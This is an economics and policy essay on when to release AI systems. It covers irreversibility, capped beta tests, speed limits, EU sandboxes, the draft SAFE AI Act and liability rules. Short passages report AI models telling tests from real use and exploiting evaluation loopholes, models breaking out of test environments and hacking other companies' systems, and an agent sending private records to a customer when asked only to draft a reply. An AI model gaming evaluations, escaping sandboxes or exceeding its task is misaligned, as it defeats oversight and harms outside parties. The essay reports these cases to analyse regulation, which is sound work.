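Before learning more, an optimistic planner expects AI to do more good than harm, and a pessimistic planner expects more harm than good. With the values used earlier for Gans's model (a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9), the dividing line between them is p = 0.25.

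When adoption is reversible, field learning always adds a reason to adopt, as in the case for early release. Lab learning doesn't affect the first-period decision, because adopting early neither improves the evidence nor limits what the planner can do later. With lab learning alone, the decision depends only on whether the planner expects AI to be worthwhile now.

When adoption is irreversible and learning happens in the lab, an optimistic planner has a reason to wait, because evidence will arrive whether or not anyone adopts, and people who have already adopted cannot benefit from it. If the laboratory has a 50 percent chance of finding a harm, the planner should adopt at once only if p is below about 0.19. If p is between 0.19 and 0.25, it is better to wait a period for the results. A pessimistic planner would not have adopted in the first place, so nothing changes. Acemoglu and Lensman's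 case for delay falls under this combination of irreversible adoption and lab learning.

When adoption cannot be undone, each extra adopter improves the evidence but is also one more person whom a warning cannot help. If p is below 0.15, everyone should still adopt. At 0.2, an optimist who could not learn would have everyone adopt, but with learning the best share is about 69 percent, and the rest wait so that a warning can protect them. At 0.28, a pessimist would avoid AI if learning were impossible, but the chance to learn makes it best for about 42 percent to adopt, because a first period without a warning would justify extending adoption to everyone. Above about 0.29, nobody should adopt, whereas the limit was 0.39 when adoption was reversible.

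These shares come from maximising Gans's payoff formula directly, because the 2024 draft misprints the expression for the best share. The draft also gives the upper limit as 0.33, but at p = 0.3 even the best trial has an expected loss of about 0.07.

Irreversibility therefore removes much of the case for having everyone adopt at once but leaves a case for a partial trial. Gans suggests that over more than two periods a pessimistic planner might begin with some adoption and expand it after enough rounds without incident. Acemoglu and Lensman come close to agreeing, acknowledging in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn about misuse and safe use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, though it might also increase the risk.

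The two papers thus differ mostly on the empirical question of where the evidence comes from. Gans accepts that laboratories may be the cheapest place to learn and recommends making their findings more precise. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that laboratory testing has become less reliable for general-purpose AI. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

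That weakens the case for waiting, but it does not make early release safe. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. If laboratory tests miss a fault and adoption is irreversible, the first users find it after they can no longer go back.

### Which uses of AI are hard to reverse

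Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, without offering data, that half of the sectors would be unable to switch back. Halving that share doubles the limit on p.

Open-weight models are the clearest case, since a developer cannot take back published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of these models "one-directional". Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. A user can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version on. If the developer finds a fault, the correction helps only those who choose to install it.

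Developers also cannot see how people use the downloaded copies, so they get less of the information that would justify releasing early. But outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than a closed one, and may find faults that its maker missed. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits before releasing open models than closed ones.

Loss of skills is a slower source of lock-in, and the one closest to the classroom example. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people who rely on AI and gradually lose the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Individuals use AI more than is best for society because they put less weight on keeping that ability than society would. Moderate use can still benefit both, but the ability can collapse once use passes a threshold. The argument is mathematical,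 so it shows how such a collapse could happen but does not show that one is under way.

Direct evidence of dependence is thinner, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found some by accident. It paid software developers to do some of their tasks with AI and others without. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks in which AI was off limits. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. The developers' reluctance also does not show that they were unable to work without AI, and it may partly reflect real gains, since METR thinks the tools had probably begun to save developers time. A company that tried to withdraw a faulty tool would still meet this resistance.

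Companies can also lock themselves in through the way they install AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written from a venture capital firm, models a company that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The cost of full deployment is unrecoverable, and a system installed early captures only some of the later improvement in AI. Leaving aside what the company learns from use, faster progress favours waiting if the chance that adopting later will pay off is greater than the share of the improvement the early system captures. If the chance is 70 percent and the share is 30 percent, faster progress is a reason to put off full deployment. This is another growth paradox, but here the reason for delay is that the system will become obsolete, not that it may be dangerous.

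In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. A company that can easily swap one AI model for another also has less reason to delay. Some lock-in is therefore a design choice, and a regulator could ask for a way to stop using a system before allowing its wide use.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled agent actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions. It classified each one separately, so the figure misses damage that builds up over a series of harmless-looking steps.

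The figure also concerns actions, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's model concerns adoption. A firm can switch off its agent but cannot unsend an email the agent has already sent. The model leaves out this kind of harm because it assumes that a sector that manages to switch back suffers no damage. If a carmaker could ground its whole fleet overnight, the model would treat its adoption as fully reversible, even if one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

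## The case for capped release under a regulator

In Gans's model, the planner does best to let either everyone or nobody use a reversible system, but a small trial is better than either if the first few thousand users reveal far more than the next few thousand. A regulator could cap the number of users, see what happens to them and to the people around them, and then decide whether to lift the cap. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles calculate how large such a trial should be and explain why the maker should not choose its size alone.

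### How large a test should be

In the model, one firm sells an AI system over two periods. In the first period, it can sell to everyone or run a beta test, a release to a limited number of real users. In the second, it can expand or withdraw the system completely. The system may harm its users, who will pay less for it because of that risk, and it may impose an external cost on the whole population. This external cost is proportional to the number of users, so a beta test on 2.5 percent of the population causes 2.5 percent of the external cost of a full release. People outside the test bear nearly all of that cost because they make up nearly all of the population.

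A test on n people reveals how harmful the system is with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the group size at which learning is certain and α is between 0 and 1. A lower α means that more can be learned from the first users. If κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 1,000 people has a 10 percent chance of success and a test on 25,000 has a 50 percent chance. At this α, quadrupling the group only doubles the chance. Gans's assumption corresponds to α = 1 with κ equal to the whole population.

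If the planner expects the system to do more good than harm, there is no test and everyone gets it at once. Otherwise each tester adds an expected loss, which the planner accepts only for the sake of information. The best test size is

n = κ × min[(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1]

where N is the population and Λ is the ratio of what the planner learns to what learning costs. The top of the ratio is the expected later gain, per member of the population, from releasing the system only if the test shows it to be worthwhile. The bottom is the expected net loss from one more tester today. The formula adds testers until the extra chance of learning that one more brings, multiplied by ΛN, has fallen to 1.

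With a population of 1,000,000, κ = 100,000 and α = 0.5, αΛN/κ is 5Λ and the exponent is 2. A planner with Λ = 0.1 therefore tests on 0.5²κ = 25,000 people, and a developer with Λ = 0.2 tests on 1²κ = 100,000. The table gives the net value of tests of different sizes, which is ΛN times the chance of learning, minus the number of testers n. Each column is in multiples of the loss that party expects from one tester.

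| People in the test | Chance of learning | Net value to the planner (Λ = 0.1) | Net value to the developer (Λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 19,000 |
| 10,000 | 32% | 22,000 | 53,000 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 50,000 | 71% | 21,000 | 91,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | −900,000 | −800,000 |

By the planner's reckoning, the developer's preferred test does as much harm as the knowledge is worth.

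With the values used earlier for Gans's model (a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9), a planner has a Λ of 0.1 when p, the probability that the system is harmful, is about 0.77. Gans's planner refused to release anything once p passed 0.39. A planner who can learn from a small group will therefore run trials of systems that are probably harmful, and will withdraw most of them.

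A statistician might not expect it, but the formula gives a smaller best test when the harm is harder to detect. If κ is 400,000 instead of 100,000, the best test shrinks from 25,000 people to 6,250, because each tester reveals less but runs the same risk.

The model always recommends some test, however dangerous the system looks, because its learning curve makes the very first users so informative. At Λ = 0.001, it recommends testing on two or three people, with a 0.5 percent chance of learning anything. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles acknowledge that a fixed cost of testing would rule out such cases. A more serious limit is that, in the model, damage is proportional to the number of users. Capping release at 25,000 people would not make a system safe if it could copy itself or help a single user do great harm.

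Testing also loses its value if nobody can undo the release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles treat irreversible release as the case in which the second period has no weight, so the planner allows systems with an expected net benefit and bans the rest. Gans's version is less strict because a planner can still extend adoption after an uneventful first period, and so may find a partial trial worthwhile.

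### Why a developer exposes too many people

The developer's ratio is higher partly because the planner counts the external harm to every household, while the developer counts at most its own share as a member of society. The developer is also assumed to be more optimistic, so it expects less harm from a tester and thinks a good result is more likely.

Either reason alone can double Λ in the worked example. A developer that would pay for all the damage but puts p at 0.65 instead of the planner's 0.77 has a Λ of 0.2. So does one that agrees with the planner about p but expects to pay for only about two-thirds of the damage.

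People who choose to build a technology are plausibly optimistic about it, though this is an assumption of the model, not a measurement. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles point out that even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree about AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn of them, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown.

A developer may still run a test voluntarily if the harm would hurt the developer itself enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles say that when they first presented their paper, many people found this implausible. They now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider deployment. In their model, the developer makes a voluntary test too large and then releases some systems that it should have abandoned given the results.

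The gap widens if users overlook harm to themselves. Someone who relies on a chatbot to write essays may notice the time saved but not the skill lost. Such users will pay full price for a harmful system, so the developer doesn't see the drop in demand that would otherwise be a reason to hold back.

### Why taxes and damages fall short

Economists usually recommend charging whoever causes an external cost. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles prove that if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, making the developer pay for damage once it occurred would alone lead it to choose the best test size and release decision.

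The result fails when the regulator and the developer disagree about p. Suppose the regulator puts p at 0.77 and the developer puts it at 0.65. The developer must pay 4 in damages for each user of a harmful system. It expects to pay 2.6 per tester, while the regulator would expect it to pay 3.1, so it tests the system on 100,000 people instead of 25,000. A developer certain that its system was safe would expect to pay nothing, so the threat of damages would not affect its decision.

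The regulator could instead charge the expected damage in advance, at its own estimate of 3.1 per tester. The developer and the regulator would then agree on the cost per tester, but the developer would still overestimate the test's value because it thinks a good result is more likely than the regulator does. The developer's Λ falls to about 0.15, and it tests on roughly 58,000 people.

A tax of about 4.2 per tester would bring this developer down to 25,000 testers. A developer that shared the regulator's pessimism would respond to the same tax by testing on only about 11,000 people, which is too few. To set the right tax, the regulator would have to know what each developer privately believes. Asking would not help, because a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. With a single tax rate, the regulator can do no better than aim at the average developer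 and accept that most tests will be the wrong size.

### Test first, then approve or withdraw

A cap avoids the problem because it depends only on the regulator's beliefs. First, the regulator either allows full release or limits the test to the number of people given by the formula. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least that many, so each sells exactly up to the limit, whatever it believes. The regulator then looks at the results and either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

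Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles show that this rule reaches the best outcome in their model and that no flat tax does. The regulator doesn't have to commit in advance, since each decision is the one it will want to make when the time comes. The rule also works when the developer could not afford to pay for a large disaster, which makes the threat of damages much less of a deterrent.

"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk, the cap is too tight. The result also assumes that the system's design is fixed. In an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer first chooses how novel its system will be, and more novel systems are more uncertain. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee an efficient outcome, because a regulator that controls only release cannot make the developer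 choose the right level of novelty.

Financial regulators adopted a similar approach before AI companies had to consider one. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced supervised trials, called regulatory sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same.

### Speed limits

In the two-period model, all the evidence comes from the test. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let evidence come from both use and the passage of time, combining the learning assumed by Gans with that assumed by Acemoglu and Lensman. They also make scaling up irreversible, so at each date a firm can expand the technology or hold it at its current level, but can't reduce it.

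The firm's interests differ from society's because it may escape part of the damage if the technology is bad, or capture more than its share of the gains if it is good. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator does not know how much more the firm knows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on how far the technology may scale by each date. For example, a regulator might allow 1 percent of the population to use a system in the first year, 10 percent in the second and everyone in the third. If a laboratory or a user reports a serious fault in the first year, the ceiling stays at 1 percent. The firm can go more slowly without penalty, but it cannot pay to go faster.

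To set the ceiling, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what is publicly known. The first theorem is that this ceiling gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm wants and however it learns. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator cannot do better than steer the technology itself, and the ceiling achieves the same result. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a better-informed firm can only improve on that result.

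The argument assumes that the firm is less cautious than society. Suppose society gains 1 from each use of a good system and loses 3 from each use of a bad one, while the firm gains 1 or loses 1. Ignoring the value of waiting, society wants to stop once p, the probability that the system is bad, passes 0.25, and the firm wants to stop only once p passes 0.5. If the firm stops below the cap because of something it has learned privately, society would have wanted to stop too. If the firm has learned privately that the system is safe, the cap prevents it from expanding as fast as it would like. Society then misses some benefits but does no worse than the regulator had planned.

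The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Other policies offer the same worst-case guarantee, such as the same ceiling combined with payments that reward the firm for scaling right up to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator would eventually want to rewrite any of these. Without the payments, for example, a firm that had privately discovered a danger would be readier to stop below the ceiling, which is better for society. A firm that expected the rules to change could also slow down or speed up simply to influence the next version. Only the plain speed limit leaves the regulator with no better policy to switch to at any point. (The proof assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels.)

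These guarantees cover the worst case rather than the average, and a regulator who could trust the firm's private evidence might do much better. A cap also cannot make a reluctant firm release faster, just as it would not have made farmers plant more new seeds while they waited for their neighbours to test them.

Slowing down can also allow time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their results to a technology that may turn from bad to good as safety research and legal rules catch up, and whose harms are harder to fix at larger scale. Anthropic's chief executive similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

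Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. By November, companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Limiting the number of customers does not protect against a system that causes damage before it has customers.

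### Europe's sandboxes and real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, sets rules according to how risky a system is. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Under Article 57, each member state must provide at least one regulatory sandbox, where a firm can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. A firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith does not face administrative fines but remains liable for damage to other people.

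Article 60 lets firms test some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The firm must submit a plan to the national authority, which can refuse it. The test may last up to six months, and the firm can extend it once by another six. The firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so the law requires the reversibility that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume.

Test subjects must give informed consent under Article 61, and can leave at any time without giving a reason. The Act makes an exception for policing, migration and border control where asking for consent would defeat the purpose of the test, as long as the test does not harm the subjects. The Act defines a subject as a person who takes part in the test, so the consent rule gives bystanders little protection.

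In June 2026 the EU amended the Act to simplify it and delay some of its rules. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval at the end of that month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main dates are now as follows:

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing outside sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2026 |
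| At least one sandbox in each member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The last of these fits the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), in which the Act takes full effect in 2028.

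Europe's approach resembles the rule that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose less closely than they think, because both kinds of test are optional. A firm can skip them and go to market once its system meets the legal requirements, and for most high-risk uses the firm checks this itself. The requirements do not apply to hiring or credit systems until December 2027, so until then the Act gives firms little reason to ask for a supervised test of such systems. Nothing in the Act sets a number of users by weighing what a test would reveal against the people it might hurt.

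Critics of the Act disagree about what is wrong with it. *Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes the Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and argues that this makes the rules less stable. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time.

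### The proposed American limits on growth

The United States has mostly sued or prosecuted companies after harm occurs. The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would move it towards control before harm occurs. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026. The draft text followed on 2 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

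*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, presumably including computing power, and require meaningful human oversight. Together these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

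Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would face civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger rules.

A cap on how quickly a system becomes more capable is closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit than to a beta test. Unlike a cap on users, it could protect bystanders from accidents inside a laboratory. It is also harder to apply, because a regulator can count users but must choose a measure of capability before it can limit growth.

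Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay its biggest problem. Two rival bills, which like the draft are not law, would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which resembles the second step of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's rule. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards.

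### Objections to a cap

Regulators usually know less than the firms they regulate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles largely set this problem aside by assuming that neither side knows the harm in advance and that both see the results of the test. In practice the firm runs the test, holds the records and may not report everything. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concede that making firms pay for damage works well if developers know much more than regulators and the two sides disagree little about the risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee allows for a better-informed firm, but the regulator gets no benefit from good news it cannot verify.

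Competition may make it harder for regulators to get good information. The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes a model by Callander and Li in which established firms and the regulator both prefer the status quo to a bad innovation. New entrants have nothing to lose, so they push for approval regardless of the harm to society, and the regulator ends up approving fewer beneficial innovations. But a regulator that relies on established firms risks capture, in which those firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Putting government evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, gives the regulator its own view of the evidence but doesn't remove that risk.

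Caps also delay or prevent useful products. In the worked example, the 25,000-person test is uninformative half of the time, and the regulator then withdraws the system. Since the regulator gives the system a 23 percent chance of being safe, about one test in nine ends with the withdrawal of a safe system. The regulator can avoid some of these withdrawals by testing again. An uninformative test leaves p unchanged, so a second test is as worthwhile as the first if enough time remains to use the results.

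In this example, a regulator who is too pessimistic does less damage than an overly optimistic developer with no cap. If the developer is right that Λ is 0.2, a cap of 25,000 people reduces the value of the test by a quarter, from the best possible 100,000 to 75,000. If the regulator is right, an uncapped test of 100,000 people loses all the value that the best test would have had. Too much caution could easily do more damage than too little when a system is probably safe and saves lives. In RAND's simulation, hundreds of thousands more people die if regulators hold back driverless cars until they are nearly perfect.

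The people who volunteer for a test may differ from later users. Every household in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model is identical, so it doesn't matter which 25,000 take part. Real testers tend to be keen on the technology and able to cope when it fails, like the prosperous Iowa farmers who planted hybrid corn first.

Suppose a system seriously harms 1 in 100 users in a vulnerable group that makes up 1 percent of a population of a million. A representative test on 25,000 people would include 250 members of the group and have a 92 percent chance of revealing at least one case of serious harm. If members of the group are only a tenth as likely as others to volunteer, the test would include about 25 of them, and the chance would fall to 22 percent. A full release would seriously harm about 100 people.

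If a regulator knows which group to look for, it can fix this fairly cheaply by requiring the firm to recruit another 225 people from that group. Requiring consent makes the problem somewhat worse, since people who agree to a test are seldom typical. The permit could help with both problems by allowing the firm to widen the release only to the kinds of people it had already tested the system on.

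A small test cannot reveal harms that depend on scale, however well its volunteers represent the population. A social media algorithm used by 25,000 people cannot polarise a national election. In the beta-test model, this is the case where κ equals the whole population, so the recommended test is small and will probably reveal nothing. A speed limit lets the regulator expand use in steps and stop at the first sign of trouble, but for these harms the sign may appear only when most people are already using the system.

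## The case for making the responsible party pay

A regulator who caps a release has to judge the danger of a system that its maker usually understands better. Another option is to let the maker decide and charge it for whatever goes wrong. A firm that must pay in full for the harms it can prevent will weigh harm to bystanders as its own loss. It will drop releases that do more harm than good, and nobody needs to approve the rest in advance.

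Courts already make people pay for accidents under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays either way. The choice matters a great deal for immature systems. Suppose a maker runs every test a reasonable firm would, but a fault still appears in the field and injures a cyclist. Under negligence the cyclist bears the loss, while under strict liability the maker pays even if nobody knew about the fault.

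Strict liability also affects how widely a firm releases a system. Suppose each use of a system earns its maker $2 and, even with all reasonable care, does an average of $3 of harm to bystanders. Under negligence, a careful maker pays for none of that harm and wants as many users as it can get. Under strict liability, it loses $1 on each use and has to make the system safer before selling it.

### When liability works better than regulation

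The standard comparison of liability and regulation is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the legal economist Steven Shavell. Two of its four considerations usually favour liability, because private parties tend to know more than a public authority about the risks they run, and because courts deal only with cases where harm occurs, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone. The other two favour regulation, because an injurer may be unable to pay for all the harm and may never be sued. According to Shavell, countries broadly follow this logic when they leave ordinary accidents to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

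His considerations give different answers for different AI systems:

| | Driverless car hits a pedestrian | AI agent leaks customers' data | AI system causes a mass disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk best? | The maker | The maker, or the firm that gave the agent access | Perhaps nobody |
| Can the responsible party pay? | Usually | Often | No |
| Will the victims sue? | Probably, since they know which car hit them | Many never learn of the leak | Only if they can trace the cause |

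The maker of a new system may know little more about its faults than its users do, because many faults show up only in use. A maker that wrongly believes its system is safe will also underestimate the damages it might owe, as in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model of beta tests.

Shavell allowed for combining regulation and liability. A regulator can set a minimum standard that even a firm with few assets must meet, and liability can then give better-informed firms a reason to exceed it.

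### Why damages can beat bans and taxes

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, ranks four policies for regulating a technology after its use has shown it to be harmful. In the model, the economy can build on either of two technologies, A and B. By the second period, people know that A is harmful but are still uncertain about B. The regulator can ban the use of A, ban research on A, tax A's users for the harm, or make the users and providers of either technology pay for any harm after it happens.

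Banning research on A is the worst of the four policies, because people go on using the existing version. Banning the use of A does better. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use, because researchers may improve A until its benefits outweigh its harm, and people could then use it. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because the tax covers only known harm. B's harm is not yet known, so its users pay no tax and act as if it were safe.

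For example, suppose each technology is worth up to 2 to a sector, depending on how well it suits that sector. The harm from A is 1.5 on the same scale, and there is a 25 percent chance that B is equally harmful. The best outcome is for about 24 percent of sectors to use A. Under a tax on A alone, only 20 percent do, and too many sectors use B. Under liability, B's users expect to pay 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.38, and about 24 percent of sectors choose A.

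Liability loses some of its advantage when firms cannot pay for the harm they cause. If B is worth at most 1, its users cannot cover harm of 1.5, so they take only part of it into account. The best share for A is then 44 percent, and liability achieves 40 percent while the tax achieves 33. The working paper's table has a plus sign where it should have a minus, which would reverse that order. Gans finds a stronger case for bans if the harm exceeds the value of even the improved technology.

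The ranking applies to the second period, after early users have discovered the harm. In the model, the prospect of damages does not change anyone's choices in the first period, so we cannot infer from it whether liability would have protected those early users. Gans also calls it "relatively optimistic" to assume that anyone could impose such damages in practice.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI agents in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of having an agent do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of having a person check the result is not, so firms have a growing incentive to use unchecked work and let others share the risk. They want liability rules that make firms account for rare, severe losses.

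Suppose an agent's task is worth $10 to a firm, and a $6 human check would prevent errors that cost outsiders $8 on average. Without liability, the firm skips the check because it keeps $10 instead of $4, although society gains only $2 from the unchecked work. If the firm must pay for the errors, unchecked work earns it $2 on average and checked work earns it $4, so it runs the check. If the check cost $9, the firm would rightly skip it even with liability, because the check would cost more than the errors it prevents.

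### When the firm cannot pay

Liability deters a firm only if the firm could pay the damages. Suppose a release earns a firm $1 million and carries a 1 percent chance of doing $200 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $2 million, so the release should not go ahead. But if the firm has only $50 million in assets, it can pay no more than that, so its expected payment is 1 percent of $50 million, or $0.5 million. The firm releases the system because it expects to gain $0.5 million, even though the expected net loss to society is $1 million.

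Any firm with less than $100 million would make the same choice. The problem also discourages testing. If the firm spent $0.6 million on a test that cut the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, it would save other people $1.8 million in expected harm, and the release would then be worth making.

| Firm's assets | Expected profit without the test | Expected profit with the test | What the firm does | Net result for everyone |
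|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.90 million | $0.39 million | Releases untested | −$1.0 million |
| $50 million | $0.50 million | $0.35 million | Releases untested | −$1.0 million |
| $100 million | $0 | $0.30 million | Tests, then releases | +$0.2 million |
| $200 million | −$1.0 million | $0.20 million | Tests, then releases | +$0.2 million |

The firm tests only if it has more than about $67 million to lose. The poorest firms are therefore the most willing to release untested systems, and they have the most to gain from doing so. Large AI companies have far more than $200 million, but the harms that worry regulators most could exceed the assets of any company.

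One remedy is to require the firm to insure itself for the full $200 million. A fair premium for the untested system would be $2 million, so the firm would not release it. If the insurer could confirm that the firm had run the test, the premium would fall to $0.2 million and the firm could release the system safely. If the insurer couldn't confirm this, the firm would have no reason to test once it was covered. The insurer would expect this and charge $2 million regardless, so the firm would not make a worthwhile release.

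Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars that cause ordinary accidents and may also cause rare disasters too costly for anyone to pay for. They find that charging the maker more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can help, even if this reduces research. Suppose the firm with $50 million also expects its system to do $0.5 million of ordinary damage. If courts awarded four times the actual loss in those cases, the firm would expect to pay $2 million for ordinary accidents and $0.5 million for a disaster, which together equal the total expected harm.

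The higher charge makes the maker more careful about how much the system can do on its own. But the charge is the same whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, so it does little to reward work aimed only at preventing disasters. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot be fully efficient in that case, and that regulations limiting extreme risk can work better.

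An essay in Noema proposes charging for near misses instead. If an AI system does a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the firm above had a 20 percent chance of such a near miss, a surcharge of $7.5 million each time would add $1.5 million to its expected costs. That would be enough to stop the release, and the firm could afford to pay the surcharge. However, a jury would find it difficult to estimate how close the disaster had been.

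Another proposal, in Lawfare, would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. American insurers already cover each other's failures through similar state schemes. If a firm with $50 million caused a $200 million disaster, its competitors would owe the other $150 million. The careless firm would still pay no more than its own $50 million, so the scheme depends on its competitors monitoring it and being able to stop its careless behavior.

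Nuclear power offers a precedent for combining these ideas. American reactor operators carry private insurance and also contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, under a law that limits their total liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends a similar approach for a narrow class of AI catastrophes, with strict, limited liability for the developer alone. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above it.

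### When the victim cannot prove it

A rich firm may also avoid paying. If victims of the $200 million disaster could prove their case only one time in four, a firm able to pay in full would expect to pay $0.5 million, the same as the firm with $50 million in assets. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages by four, but few firms could pay $800 million.

Victims' claims are hard to prove because the firm usually holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants strict liability for the most powerful AI, argues that victims cannot show negligence when the relevant design and safety choices are made inside a few laboratories. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim must still show that the system caused the harm. That is easy enough for a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, but much harder for a job applicant rejected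 by a faulty screening tool, who may not know that the employer used one.

AI agents make it harder to assign blame. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) separates the roles of the developer, who sets the agent's default behaviour, the business, which gives it passwords and spending limits, and the user, who makes the request. If an agent asked to draft a reply instead sends private records to a customer, choices by all three may have contributed, and each can blame the others.

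De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the developer or the operator should pay when a system produces false output. In their model, charging operators can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and the best rule may change as the technology develops. By that reasoning, a small business that can't inspect a model should not pay for its hidden faults, though it might reasonably pay for losses caused by giving an agent access to all its bank accounts.

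The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also lead developers to investigate risks less, because what they learn could help a plaintiff. This is a serious problem for field learning, which needs firms to record failures and tell others about them. Liability would also make each of the ten firms considering a bookkeeping agent more reluctant to go first.

### What juries and legislators have decided

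The clearest test so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on killed one bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured another, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed its third, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

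The split of fault matters because Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. The driver's share was about $86 million, far more than an ordinary driver can pay. Without the punitive damages, the maker, the one defendant that could have covered the whole loss, would have owed a third of it. Some states instead let a victim collect the full amount from any party at fault, which protects bystanders better but can leave a maker paying for a driver's carelessness.

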